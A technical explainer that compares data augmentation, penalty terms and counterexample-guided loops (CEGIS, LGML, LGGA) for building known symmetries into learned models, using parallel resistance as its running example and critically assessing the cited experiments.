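Mirrored data can avoid the violation that a finite penalty weight normally leaves, because it gives the model the same target at both inputs. Suppose the measurements are 1.1 at (2, 3) and 1.3 at (3, 2). If we copy each label to the mirrored input, both inputs have both labels, and a flexible model trained with squared error predicts their average, 1.2, at both. If we instead keep only the two original points and add w(a − b)² to the sum of their squared errors, where a and b are the model's outputs at the two inputs, the outputs still differ by 0.2/(1 + 2w).

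The identity extends to any number of transformations. The average squared error over the copies equals the squared error of the mean output plus the variance of the outputs. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) found similar averaging and variance-penalty effects in classifiers that compare each input with the training examples.

Leen (1995), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, worked out the relation for transformations drawn from any probability distribution. Leen's formula starts from the error on the original points alone, so an extra term appears. For a swap with equal weights, the average error is

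(a − y)² + ½(a − b)² + (a − y)(b − a)

In the example with outputs of 1.5 and 0.9, these terms are 0.09, 0.18 and −0.18. Dropping the last term would give a loss of 0.27 instead of 0.09. That term is zero if the candidate is already symmetric, or if its output at each input equals the average label there. Leen therefore claims only that the two methods can have the same optimum, and warns that training may approach it differently.

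Leen found that the penalty weight equals the variance of the transformation when the transformations are small. If we rotate images by random angles with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the penalty is 0.01 times the squared rate at which the output changes with the angle. The rule doesn't hold for large rotations, or for swaps, which can't be made small.

Niyogi, Girosi and Poggio (1998), in *Incorporating prior information in machine learning by creating virtual examples*, likewise show that virtual examples are equivalent to a penalty "in some contexts". They also warn that creating such examples is difficult in real recognition tasks. Swapping two resistances is easy, but turning a photograph of a face into a correct view from another angle requires knowing the face's shape.

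### Away from the measured points

Mirrored data penalize asymmetry only at the measured inputs and their mirror images. Consider the candidate

g(r1, r2) = r1 r2/(r1 + r2) + (r1 − r2)(r1 + r2 − 5)

The added product is zero at (2, 3) and (3, 2), so g fits both points exactly. But g returns 54.9 ohms at (10, 1) and −53.1 ohms at (1, 10), while the true value at both is 0.91 ohms. An unlabelled virtual example at (10, 1) would show the asymmetry.

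Simpler models avoid this problem. If we fit c1 r1 + c2 r2 to enough mirrored data, a single pair of coefficients has the lowest error. Exchanging c1 and c2 gives the same error, so the best pair must have c1 = c2, and the fitted formula is symmetric at every input. A large neural network usually has many settings that fit the mirrored data equally well, so fitting the data doesn't ensure that the network is symmetric. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) shows that augmentation combined with regularization, which adds a preference for some parameter settings over others, can produce a trained model that respects the symmetry.

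### Copied noise and shifted inputs

A copied label includes the error of the original measurement. If R(2, 3) is 1.2 but the instrument reads 1.3, the mirrored point is also labeled 1.3. Ten measurements and their mirror images make 20 rows of data but contain only ten independent errors. Software that treats the rows as independent will understate the uncertainty of an average by a factor of √2. A test on held-out data is also unreliable if a point is in the training set and its mirror image is in the test set. Splitting the data before copying prevents this.

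Some transformations enlarge the error. When a change of units turns (2, 3) into (20, 30), a reading of 1.3 that should have been 1.2 becomes 13 instead of 12. The squared error grows a hundredfold unless the user divides the error by the scale factor of 10 before squaring it.

Generated points also change which inputs dominate the loss. Suppose the user adds 990 zero-condition points to ten measurements. The constant function 0 has no error on the added points, so its average error is only one hundredth of its average error on the measurements. By choosing how many points to add, the user has in effect given the zero condition a penalty weight of 99 relative to the data. Averaging the error separately over measurements and generated points makes that weight explicit.

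Adding mirrored points can also shift the distribution of inputs. If a laboratory always connects a resistor of 1 to 10 ohms as r1 and one of 100 to 1,000 ohms as r2, every mirrored point lies in a region the laboratory never uses. The mirrored points have correct labels, but a model with few parameters may fit the useful region less well because it must also fit the mirrored one.

### How much the copies help

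The main theoretical result is that averaging over transformed copies of the data reduces variance, the part of the error that changes from one data set to the next. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) is built on the orbit of an input, the set of all inputs that the known transformations can turn it into. For example, the orbit of (2, 3) under swapping is (2, 3) and (3, 2). Chen and colleagues prove that if we fit the model to every transformed version of the data and average the estimates, the average has the same bias as the original estimate and no more variance.

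The proof assumes that transforming the data leaves its distribution unchanged, including the distribution of the inputs, so it does not cover a laboratory that always connects the smaller resistor first, even though R is exactly symmetric. When the transformation changes the distribution slightly, averaging still reduces variance but adds some bias, so augmentation can make the result worse.

The gain depends on what the model would have to learn without the copies. For large data sets, Chen and colleagues show that the gain grows with how much the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters varies between an example and its copies. The model c r1 r2/(r1 + r2), whose only parameter is c, is symmetric for every c, so the slope is the same at (2, 3) and (3, 2) and copying adds nothing. For the model c1 r1 + c2 r2, adding mirrored copies effectively leaves one coefficient to estimate instead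 of two.

Two resistors have two orderings, but ten in parallel have 3,628,800. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, asked whether a random sample of the transformations is enough. They studied models that add up a fixed set of functions with adjustable coefficients. Up to a constant factor, the number of transformations needed is the number of coefficients in the full model divided by the number in its symmetric version. A linear formula for ten resistances has 11 coefficients, counting the constant, and its symmetric version has two, so the ratio is 5.5 and the required sample is far smaller than 3.6 million. A sample of that size gives nearly the full statistical benefit, but the model becomes only approximately symmetric. Tahmasebi and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible model needs every transformation to become exactly symmetric through augmentation.

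A user with a fixed set of copies can either copy the labels or penalize differences between the outputs, and neither result above shows which is better. Yang, Dong and colleagues compared the two in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022), using a linear model with d inputs, N measurements and noise of variance σ². Let k be the number of input dimensions that the transformation changes. If training requires equal outputs for each example and its copies, the expected error is (d − k)σ²/N. With copied labels it is (d − k + d′)σ²/N, where d′ lies between 0 and k. For 30 inputs, 50 measurements, σ² = 1 and k = 25, the expected error is 0.1 with equal outputs required and between 0.1 and 0.6 with copied labels.

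The extra error d′ arises because the model can fit copied noise as if it were a real effect of the transformation. In a linear model with a complete set of swapped copies, d′ is zero, because both points in a pair have the same label error, whereas an asymmetry would show up as opposite errors. The penalty has an advantage for transformations such as doubling an input, the example Yang and colleagues used.

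They also compared the methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 10,000 labelled images and seven altered copies of each. Test accuracy was 62.8% without the copies, 69.4% with copied labels and 70.6% with the best penalty weight. But with weights of 1 and 20, the penalty did slightly worse than copying labels, so copying is a reasonable choice for someone who cannot tune the weight. The penalty helped most with one altered copy per image, reaching 70.1% compared with 67.9% for copying labels.

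The effects of augmentation are harder to analyze for neural networks, partly because the augmented copies are not independent. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) derives the error for networks in which training adjusts only the last layer, and finds that augmentation can have competing effects on that error.

### Generated images as virtual examples

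Uniform random points can cover the two inputs of R, but random pixels almost always look like static rather than photographs. A classifier can respond consistently to static but inconsistently to pictures of cars. Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu (2025), in *Generative Hints*, therefore took their virtual examples from StyleGAN3, a neural network that turns random numbers into realistic images. They trained one generator on the training images of each data set, without the labels.

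Training then alternated between two steps. First, the classifier learned from a batch of labelled images altered by ordinary data augmentation. Next, the generator produced an equal number of new images, and the program altered each one and penalized any difference between the classifier's predictions for the original and altered versions. This penalty, the hint loss, is half the sum over the classes of (p − q) log(p/q), where p and q are the class probabilities for the two versions. It is zero when the predictions are identical.

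Dimnaku and colleagues tested three kinds of alteration separately: flips with small shifts and rotations, changes in brightness and color, and random cropping. The baseline applied the same alterations to the labelled images but used no virtual examples. The four data sets contained cars, aircraft, birds and flowers, with 100 to 200 classes and between 2,040 and 8,144 training images each. They trained two kinds of network, ViT-B and Swin-B, both already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The table gives averages over the three kinds of alteration and five runs of each.

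| Images | Network | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with hints | Baseline hint loss | Hint loss with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ViT-B | 90.15% | 90.77% | 0.714 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Aircraft | ViT-B | 83.77% | 85.09% | 0.722 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Birds | ViT-B | 88.09% | 88.75% | 0.571 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Flowers | ViT-B | 98.99% | 99.46% | 0.196 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cars | Swin-B | 92.30% | 92.95% | 0.749 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
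| Aircraft | Swin-B | 91.17% | 91.53% | 0.772 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Birds | Swin-B | 90.30% | 90.88% | 0.460 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Flowers | Swin-B | 99.60% | 99.67% | 0.176 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of data set, network and alteration, by 0.6 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 2.1 points, for changes in brightness and color on the aircraft data set, and the smallest was 0.04. The paper does not report how much the five runs varied, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all 24 combinations.

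The hint loss fell by a factor of at least 200, and in some cases by more than a million, but accuracy rose little. The identity for mirrored data helps explain why. The squared error on a pair of inputs is the squared error of the average output plus the square of half the difference between the two outputs. A penalty on the difference directly reduces only the second term. A classifier that mistakes one car model for another in both the bright and the dark version of a picture has zero hint loss but is still wrong.

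Most changes in the predicted probabilities also leave accuracy unchanged. With two classes, a shift from 90% to 70% for the correct class gives a hint loss of 0.135, but the classifier chooses the same class both times. The baseline's large hint losses may therefore have caused few mistakes. Accuracy on flowers also had little room to improve, since ViT-B's gain of 0.47 points removed almost half of its remaining errors.

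The classifier may instead have learned to recognize generated images and give nearly the same output for all of them. That would also bring the hint loss close to zero, just as the constant 0 satisfies the symmetry of R. The gains in accuracy suggest that this doesn't fully explain the low hint loss, but the hint losses in the table can't rule it out because they come only from generated images.

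It is also unclear from the comparison how much the generator contributed. Dimnaku and colleagues report no run that applied the same penalty to the real training images, which is what Yang and colleagues did on CIFAR-100. In the tests with flips, the baseline flipped half of the labelled images while the runs with hints flipped all of them, so the virtual examples were not the only difference between the two conditions. Dimnaku and colleagues chose the penalty weight using the brightness test on cars, where all seven weights they tried beat the baseline.

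The gains were smaller on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The paper reports an average improvement of 1.29%, which is a relative reduction in squared error, not a gain in accuracy. The error fell for seven of the nine categories and rose slightly for the other two. Only shifts and rotations were suitable, because brightness can carry medical information and cropping can remove the relevant part of the image.

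A poor generator removes the benefit. Dimnaku and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. For cars with changes in brightness and color, Swin-B reached 92.13% with a generator at a distance of 5.3, 91.59% at 14.5 and 91.09% at 30.8, compared with a baseline of 91.11% without a generator.

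Training a good generator takes a lot of computation relative to these gains. Each generator processed about 5 million images in training, counting repeats, on an H100 GPU. The classifier for cars processed about 1.6 million labelled images over its 200 passes through the data, and the one for flowers about 0.4 million, both at a lower resolution. The hint steps add more computation because each generated image goes through the classifier twice. However, one generator per data set can be reused for all three kinds of alteration and both networks.

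## How does a counterexample feedback loop work?

Random draws and image generators produce virtual examples without regard to the current candidate, so many of the points land where the candidate already has the required property. A counterexample feedback loop searches for inputs at which the candidate breaks a known property, and trains on those. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Fit a candidate to the training data.
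2. Run a checker, which may do anything from evaluating a few points to attempting a formal proof.
3. If the checker finds no counterexample, stop and return the candidate.
4. If it finds one, add that input to the training data with its correct output, and go back to step 1.

### Programs with holes

The loop comes from program synthesis. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues built it in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006) for programmers who know the outline of a fast routine but not every detail. The programmer writes a slow but plainly correct version of the routine, and a fast version with holes in place of the difficult constants. One example finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word, so 10100111 gives 00001000. The fast version adds an unknown constant to the word and flips every bit of the result, adds a second unknown constant to the original word, and keeps the 1s that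 the two results share. The correct constants are 0 and 1.

The constants must make the two versions agree on every input, and a 32-bit word has more than four billion values. The program therefore starts with one random input and uses a solver to find constants that work for it. A second solver looks for an input on which the completed routine and the slow version disagree. The program adds that input to a list with the first one, and the first solver looks for constants that work for the whole list. For a routine that counts the 1s in a 16-bit word, the loop determined 173 unknown bits in 21 rounds, although the word has 65,536 possible values.

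The method later became known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) hypothesizes that it is fast because, for most sketches, a few inputs cover all the awkward cases. A lookup table for adding two 4-bit numbers is an exception. Each input reveals only one entry of the table, so the loop had to work through every input.

Solar-Lezama acknowledges an "intellectual debt" to abstraction refinement, a way of checking designs that have too many states to examine one by one. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues check a simplified model that treats several states as one. For example, a model of a traffic light might merge green and yellow into "go". The merged light can stay on "go" forever, so the program reports that it may never turn red. The real light cannot do this, so the program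 splits the merged state and checks again. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, the program found a subtle error after three such refinements.

Abstraction refinement and CEGIS both start with too little detail and use failures to decide what to add. Abstraction refinement keeps the design fixed, and a counterexample may be a false alarm, whereas CEGIS changes the candidate in response to a real counterexample.

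Błądek and Krawiec applied the loop to symbolic regression. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) reports their observation that genetic programming by itself is very unlikely to produce formulas that satisfy the constraints. The loop is also currently used with neural networks. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a network to be a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls along every path of a physical system and so proves that the system settles down. An SMT solver searches for states where the energy does not fall, and training continues on those states. The states need no labels because any function that meets the requirements is acceptable.

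In program synthesis, the slow routine determines the correct output for every input, so a program that passes the check is correct. Fitting an unknown function is harder because a model can satisfy the symmetry and zero condition of R and still be wrong.

### Two resistors, worked by hand

Suppose we have measured R(2, 2) = 1 and R(3, 6) = 2, and we know the symmetry and the zero condition. The learning method tries linear formulas first, then formulas with products and quotients.

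| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Point added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r2/4 + 1/2 | gives 2 at (3, 6) but 1.25 at (6, 3) | (6, 3), label 2 |
| 2 | 0.2(r1 + r2) + 0.2 | gives 1.2 at (5, 0), where R = 0 | (5, 0), label 0 |
| 3 | r1 r2/(r1 + r2) | none, leaving out (0, 0) | none |

Many linear formulas fit the two measurements, including r2/4 + 1/2. After the first counterexample, the only linear formula that still fits is 0.2(r1 + r2) + 0.2, which gives 1 at (2, 2) and 2 at both (3, 6) and (6, 3). The second counterexample rules it out. No linear formula fits all four points, so the method must move on to products and quotients, where it finds that the true formula fits all four.

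The four points do not single out the true formula, however. Here is another that fits them:

g(r1, r2) = r1 r2 (13 − r1 − r2)/36

The longer formula gives 1 at (2, 2), 2 at (3, 6) and (6, 3), and 0 at (5, 0). It is also symmetric and zero whenever either input is zero, so a perfect checker would find no violation of those two properties. Yet for two 10-ohm resistors it gives −19.4 ohms instead of 5. The method arrives at the true formula because it favors simple formulas and the true one is shorter. That bias is an assumption about the target function, separate from the data and the known properties. A third property, that resistance is never negative, would let the checker reject the longer formula at (10, 10).

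The counterexample (6, 3) also made this example easier. The first candidate breaks symmetry for every pair of unequal resistors, so the checker could have returned (1, 9) instead. We had not measured its mirror image, (9, 1), so labeling (1, 9) would have required a new measurement.

Jha and Seshia (2015) point out in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that a check need not supply the label for a counterexample, so the learner may need a separate query to get one. Krawiec and colleagues use the solver to find out when such a query is unnecessary. Before the search starts, the solver looks for an input with two different permitted outputs. When the task is to return the larger of two integers, no such input exists, so the specification determines every label.

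### Logic guided machine learning

*LGML* (Scott, Panju and Ganesh, 2020) applied the loop to learning mathematical functions from data. The user supplies a small set of labelled points and a known property. Symbolic regression or a neural network must fit the points almost perfectly. An SMT solver then looks for an input at which the fitted function breaks the property.

A learned function rarely satisfies an equation exactly, so the solver's query includes a tolerance ε. For a property of the form A = B, such as g(r1, r2) = g(r2, r1), the solver searches for an input where |A − B| > ε. For a property of the form A > B, it searches for an input where B − A > ε. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds to within ε. Scott and colleagues represented the function with 16-bit numbers and used the CVC4 solver.

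LGML adds only the strongest counterexample, the input with the largest violation. Since each query only tells us whether some violation exceeds ε, LGML finds the largest one by bisection. It starts with the smallest violation that matters. If the solver finds no counterexample at that tolerance, the loop is finished. Otherwise LGML doubles ε until the solver finds none, which puts the largest violation between the last two values, and then repeatedly halves that interval. (The paper has the doubling stop when the solver finds a counterexample, which must be a slip, since it has already found one by then.)

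Suppose the search starts with the earlier candidate, r2/4 + 1/2, resistances from 0 to 10 ohms and a tolerance of 0.01. The candidate breaks symmetry by |r1 − r2|/4, so the largest violation is 2.5, at (0, 10) and (10, 0). Doubling the tolerance gives counterexamples at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.28, but none at 2.56. Repeatedly halving the interval between 1.28 and 2.56 then gives counterexamples at 1.92, 2.24, 2.40 and 2.48, but none at 2.52. After 14 queries, the largest violation is known to lie between 2.48 and 2.52, and the last counterexample is close to one of the two corners.

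LGML then needs an oracle to label the counterexample, which in a laboratory means running another experiment every round. Later methods avoid the oracle by using only points that the known properties can label.

### The sine experiment

Scott and colleagues tested LGML on the Pythagorean theorem and the sine function, and give results for the sine. The known property was sin²x + cos²x = 1. Because the cosine is the derivative of the sine, they could write it as

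g(x)² + g′(x)² = 1

and check it on the candidate alone. The candidate was a neural network with two hidden layers of three nodes each. At the 30th iteration, with 32 training points in all, its root-mean-square error on 10,000 test points was 0.037. An ordinary network trained without the loop had a larger error even with 100,000 training points. Scott and colleagues describe this as an improvement in data efficiency of several orders of magnitude.

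The evidence for that claim is weak. The equation does not identify the sine, since sin(x + c) satisfies it for every number c, as do the constants 1 and −1. So does a curve that rises like a sine to 1, stays flat for any distance and then comes down again. If the network had learned the cosine, the solver would have found no violation. The labels from the oracle had to rule out these alternatives, while the equation only determined where to take the next measurement.

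The baseline's larger error may mean that training failed to find a good setting of the network's parameters, a problem that more data may not fix. A network with one input, one output and two layers of three nodes has just 22 parameters, and 100,000 points should be more than enough to determine them. LGML found a setting with an error of 0.037. If the baseline had the same structure and range of inputs, that setting was available to it too.

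A fairer test would train the same network on 32 well-chosen points, such as evenly spaced ones, but Scott and colleagues do not report one. This is a serious omission because the target is easy to approximate. Joining 32 evenly spaced points on one full period of the sine with straight lines gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.003. Spreading the same number of points over three periods gives about 0.024, which is still below 0.037, and neither calculation uses a network, solver or known property. The paper also does not report that the solver ever proved the property for the final network, so the experiment shows a low error after 30 rounds but not a completed loop.

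In *Generational Computation Reduction in Informal Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, Helmuth, Pantridge and colleagues (2024) compared counterexamples with other points more directly. They evolved programs for 12 problems, each with 100 to 250 labelled cases. The search began with ten random cases. Whenever a program passed all the cases in use, the search added one that the program failed. This worked significantly better than keeping a fixed subsample. But compared with a search that used all the cases and the same number of program executions, the basic method was significantly better on one problem and worse on four.

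The basic method often stalled because no program passed all the active cases, so the search received no new ones. Helmuth and colleagues therefore added a failed case whenever 25 generations had passed without a new case. On a problem about Scrabble scores, 50 of 100 runs succeeded, compared with 13 when the search used all the cases from the start. Since every case already had a label, these gains came from using computation better, and we cannot infer from them how many measurements a loop with an oracle would save.

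### When the loop must end

The loop must end if there are finitely many candidates, the program keeps every old counterexample, and each new candidate gets all of them right. Each counterexample then rules out at least the candidate that failed on it, so with N candidates the loop finds one that passes or runs out of candidates within N rounds. A finite set of inputs also guarantees an end, because no input can be a counterexample twice. Solar-Lezama and colleagues rely on this second argument. Jha and Seshia (2014) point out in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that the loop may or may not end if there are infinitely many candidates.

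Discarding old counterexamples can make the loop cycle. Suppose we fit only linear formulas to the resistor data and store just the two measurements and the latest counterexample. When that counterexample is (6, 3), the fit is 0.2(r1 + r2) + 0.2, which fails at (5, 0). When (5, 0) replaces (6, 3), the fit becomes (5 − r1 + 2r2)/7, which gives the correct 0 at (5, 0) but 5/7 instead of 2 at (6, 3). Then (6, 3) replaces (5, 0), the first formula returns, and the two alternate forever. If we had kept all four points, we would have stopped after finding that no linear formula fits them.

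Neural networks technically meet the condition of finitely many candidates, because a computer stores each parameter with limited precision. But 22 parameters of 16 bits each have about 10¹⁰⁶ possible settings, too many for the bound to be useful. Ordinary training also tends to leave a small error at every point. The checker can then return the same counterexample again, and adding it a second time eliminates no candidates. This is one reason LGML requires a nearly perfect fit.

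The loop can run forever even if the learner keeps every counterexample and satisfies all of them. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a simple example. The candidate is g(x) = θ − x, with one parameter θ, and its output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. Any θ of at least 1 is correct, but the learner always chooses the θ closest to zero that satisfies the counterexamples so far. It starts at θ = 0. If the checker returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on toward 1/2, θ follows these values and never reaches even 1/2. If the checker instead returned the x that violates the requirement most, it would return x = 1 first, and the loop would end after one correction.

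A tolerance also stops this run. If a counterexample must break the rule by more than 0.01, each one lies more than 0.01 beyond the last, so there can be at most 100 of them. The argument extends to other candidates that satisfy the property at all the old counterexamples. If the violation changes by at most L per unit of distance, a new violation larger than ε must be more than ε/L away from every old counterexample, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many points that far apart. This requires the same L to hold in every round, but a flexible network can become steeper from round to round, correcting each counterexample with a narrow dip and leaving nearby inputs wrong.

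Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for linear models under linear rules on a bounded region with flat sides, provided that the checker returns the strongest counterexample. The largest violation of a linear rule is always at a corner of the region, and a square of resistances has only four corners. They also found a network for which the loop never ends when the inputs are unbounded. They left open whether the loop always ends for neural networks on bounded inputs, which is the usual case in practice. In their experiments, though, repairs with arbitrary counterexamples usually succeeded, and on the larger networks they took less time in most cases than repairs with the strongest ones.

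"Strongest" here refers to the size of the violation. Jha and Seshia instead studied the smallest counterexamples, meaning the simplest inputs, and proved that any problem the loop can solve with them, it can also solve with arbitrary counterexamples. Their result covers whether the loop eventually finds the right program, not how many rounds it takes.

In genetic programming, the loop can stall if the solver checks only programs that pass every existing test. One difficult test can then keep the search from receiving new counterexamples for many generations. Krawiec and colleagues therefore introduced a threshold that lets a program go to the solver after passing, for example, 75% of the tests.

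### Active learning and adversarial training

In active learning, the learning method chooses which inputs an oracle should label, commonly those where its prediction is uncertain or where several plausible candidates disagree. LGML is a form of active learning, but it chooses the input where the candidate most clearly breaks a known property.

The two ways of choosing find different errors. The formulas r1 r2/(r1 + r2) and r1 r2 (13 − r1 − r2)/36 both fit the four resistor points and satisfy both known properties, so a counterexample search finds nothing wrong with either. Jha and Seshia describe a "distinguishing input" query, which looks for a second candidate that fits the same examples and an input where the two candidates differ. Here it could return (10, 10), where the formulas give 5 and −19.4 ohms, and a single measurement would decide between them. However, a counterexample can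 reveal an error that all the plausible candidates share, even before anyone takes a measurement.

Adversarial training works more like the loop. An attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer, and training then uses the altered image with the original label. Boetius and colleagues treat such an attack as a checker for one property, that the class should stay the same within a small distance of a given image. An attack can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists.

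Adversarial training usually generates new attacks against the current network at each step and discards the old ones, so the argument that the loop must end does not apply. It also typically lowers the worst-case loss near each image, whereas Boetius and colleagues require the repaired network to satisfy the property everywhere in a region. Finally, it gives each new point the label of a nearby one. This works for images because a barely visible change to a picture of a car leaves it a picture of a car. But the output of a continuous function generally changes with its input. R(3, 6) is 2 ohms and R(3.1, 6) is about 2.04, so copying the first label to the second point would teach the model a small error.

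## What is gained by using the same facts in both the loss and the data?

LGML needed an oracle to label the counterexamples that its solver found. Logic guided genetic algorithms (LGGA), which Ashok and colleagues introduced in 2020, need neither the solver nor the oracle. LGGA uses each known property both to add a penalty to every formula's score and to generate new labelled points when the best formula breaks the property. A run produces a formula and an enlarged table of data that the user can pass to another symbolic regression program.

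### The algorithm

The user starts with a small table of labelled points and a list of known properties. In Ashok's released code, the user writes one function that measures violations and a separate one that generates points. LGGA then works as follows:

1. Create a population of random formulas.
2. Score each formula by a weighted sum of its squared error on the table and its "truth error", defined below.
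3. Select the better formulas, and mutate and recombine them to make a new generation.
4. Take the best formula and test every property at the inputs in the table.
5. If the formula breaks a property, use that property to make new labelled points from existing ones, and add them to the table.
6. Stop if the error is low enough or the generation limit is reached. Otherwise return to step 2.

The truth error of a candidate g is

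(1/|T|) Σ max v(g, x)

where T is the set of known properties, v(g, x) is the violation of one of them at the input x, and the maximum runs over the inputs in the table. LGGA thus finds the worst violation of each property and averages over the properties. This average has an odd side effect. If a formula's worst violations of two properties are 2.4 and 2.0, its truth error is 2.2. Adding a third property that the formula satisfies lowers the truth error to 1.47, although the formula is no better. The text of the 2020 paper describes a sum, which would avoid this, but the formula divides by the number of properties. The paper does not give the weights of the two errors.

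Testing a property only at the inputs in the table takes very little time. *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models* (Kubalík, Derner and Babuška, 2023) contrasts these "computationally light" checks with the SMT solver of Błądek and Krawiec. But LGGA cannot detect a violation at any input outside the table.

LGGA needs no oracle because it adds only points whose labels follow from the table and the known properties, such as the mirror images of measured points. A rule about a function's sign doesn't determine a label, so it can be used only in the truth error. For Coulomb's law, the rule that like charges repel can raise the truth error of a formula that predicts attraction, but it doesn't give the size of the force, which a new data point would need.

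*Logic Guided Genetic Algorithms (Student Abstract)*, a two-page version published in 2021 by Ashok, Scott and colleagues, treats any candidate that is inconsistent with a property as incorrect. The properties the user supplies must therefore be exactly true. The user also has to know some properties to begin with, and each new equation needs its own hand-written functions.

### Two routes to the same correction

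Suppose we have measured R(2, 3) = 1.2 and R(3, 6) = 2, and we know that R is symmetric and satisfies the zero condition. The candidate 0.8r1 − 0.4 fits both measurements exactly but does not depend on r2. The candidate r1 r2/8 fits neither measurement but has both properties. It is also one mutation away from the true law, since replacing the 8 with r1 + r2 gives r1 r2/(r1 + r2).

We do not square the violations here, and we test the zero condition by setting either resistance to zero. The two measurements also give two mirrored points and four zero points, (2, 0), (0, 3), (3, 0) and (0, 6). Together with the measurements themselves, these make a table of eight points.

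| Score | 0.8r1 − 0.4 | r1 r2/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on the two measurements | 0 | 0.13 |
| Truth error | 2.2 | 0 |
| Sum of the two, with equal weights | 2.2 | 0.13 |
| Mean squared error on all eight points, without a penalty | 1.52 | 0.07 |

On the measurements alone, the wrong kind of formula ranks above the right kind. Either the penalty or the added points would reverse this ranking by itself, so using both gains nothing here.

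This overlap is general, because zero points and mirrored points already act as penalties through the squared error. If the table contains an input and its mirror image with the same label, a formula that is asymmetric there must miss at least one of the two labels. The data error therefore already penalizes the asymmetry, and the truth error penalizes it again with a different weight.

LGGA also quickly runs out of points to add in step 5. By swapping and zeroing, it can turn the two measurements into at most ten points, not counting (0, 0).

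Using both can still help because the truth error covers sign rules and bounds, which the table cannot. The truth error also responds to the worst violation, while the squared error averages over all the points. The table can be used with a program whose loss the user cannot edit.

But a strong penalty can also limit data generation. LGGA adds points only when the best formula breaks a property. If "best" refers to the combined score, then with equal weights, r1 r2/8 wins and passes both tests, so LGGA adds no points. Another program given the table at that stage would get only the two original measurements. For 0.8r1 − 0.4 to win and trigger new points, the penalty's weight would have to be below about 0.06. In practice, the early generations probably contain enough bad formulas to trigger some new points, but the number depends on weights that the paper does not report.

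Generating every possible point before the search starts would avoid the problem. Ashok and colleagues describe a comparison with this simpler method but give no figures for it.

### Tests on physics formulas

In the first experiment, Ashok and colleagues compared LGGA with a plain genetic algorithm on 16 physics equations, giving both the same number of data points. LGGA found five of the equations at least once in 15 runs, and the plain algorithm found none.

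That is a lenient standard. An algorithm that succeeds in only 5% of runs has a 54% chance of solving an equation at least once in 15 runs, so a solved equation and an unsolved one may differ by a single lucky run. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to luck. If both algorithms were equally likely to be the one that solved each of the five equations, LGGA would get all five with probability 1/32, about 3%. LGGA probably helped, but the experiment changed the loss and the data together, so we can't tell which change mattered. LGGA's own search also failed on the other 11 equations.

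The second experiment used stronger search programs, Eureqa and its commercial competitor TuringBot. Ashok and colleagues first gave each program many random points, then reduced the number until the program no longer found the equation within 15 minutes. They repeated the procedure with points from a table that LGGA had enlarged. The results below give the mean and deviation, over five repetitions, of the minimum number of points each program needed to find the equation.

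| Formula | Eureqa with LGGA | Eureqa alone | TuringBot with LGGA | TuringBot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistance | 8 ± 2 | 21 ± 3 | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Snell's law | 6 ± 1 | 14 ± 2 | 6 ± 1 | 10 ± 2 |
| Coulomb's law | 6 ± 1 | 14 ± 2 | 2 ± 0 | 2 ± 0 |
| Gas law | 6 ± 3 | 15 ± 4 | 4 ± 0 | 4 ± 0 |
| Reflection of light | 200 ± 40 | not found | 600 ± 100 | not found |
| Distance between two points | 200 ± 100 | not found | 2000 ± 800 | not found |
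| Bell curve | 190 ± 100 | not found | 300 ± 50 | 800 ± 200 |
| Gravitational energy | 13 ± 5 | 23 ± 3 | 10 ± 5 | 25 ± 7 |
| Center of mass | 22 ± 3 | 38 ± 5 | 7 ± 0 | 14 ± 3 |
| Angular momentum | 23 ± 6 | 48 ± 7 | 11 ± 3 | 20 ± 5 |
| Speed of sound | 23 ± 5 | 55 ± 6 | 1300 ± 750 | 2000 ± 700 |
| Magnetic precession, gqB/2m | 15 ± 4 | 40 ± 3 | 18 ± 3 | 25 ± 4 |

Eureqa needed fewer points for every equation, and most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. TuringBot's results are more mixed, with no change for three equations and heavily overlapping ranges for the speed of sound.

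Eureqa found three equations with the enlarged table that it did not find without it, and TuringBot found two. One of Eureqa's three is the bell curve. The user supplied its value at zero, which reveals the only unusual constant in the formula, so this success is less impressive than the other two.

The final search in these tests used the properties only as data. The truth error affected which formulas LGGA ranked best, and therefore which points it generated, but Eureqa and TuringBot then searched with their ordinary losses. The largest reported gains are therefore evidence for adding the generated points to the data, and only indirect evidence for using the properties in both the loss and the data.

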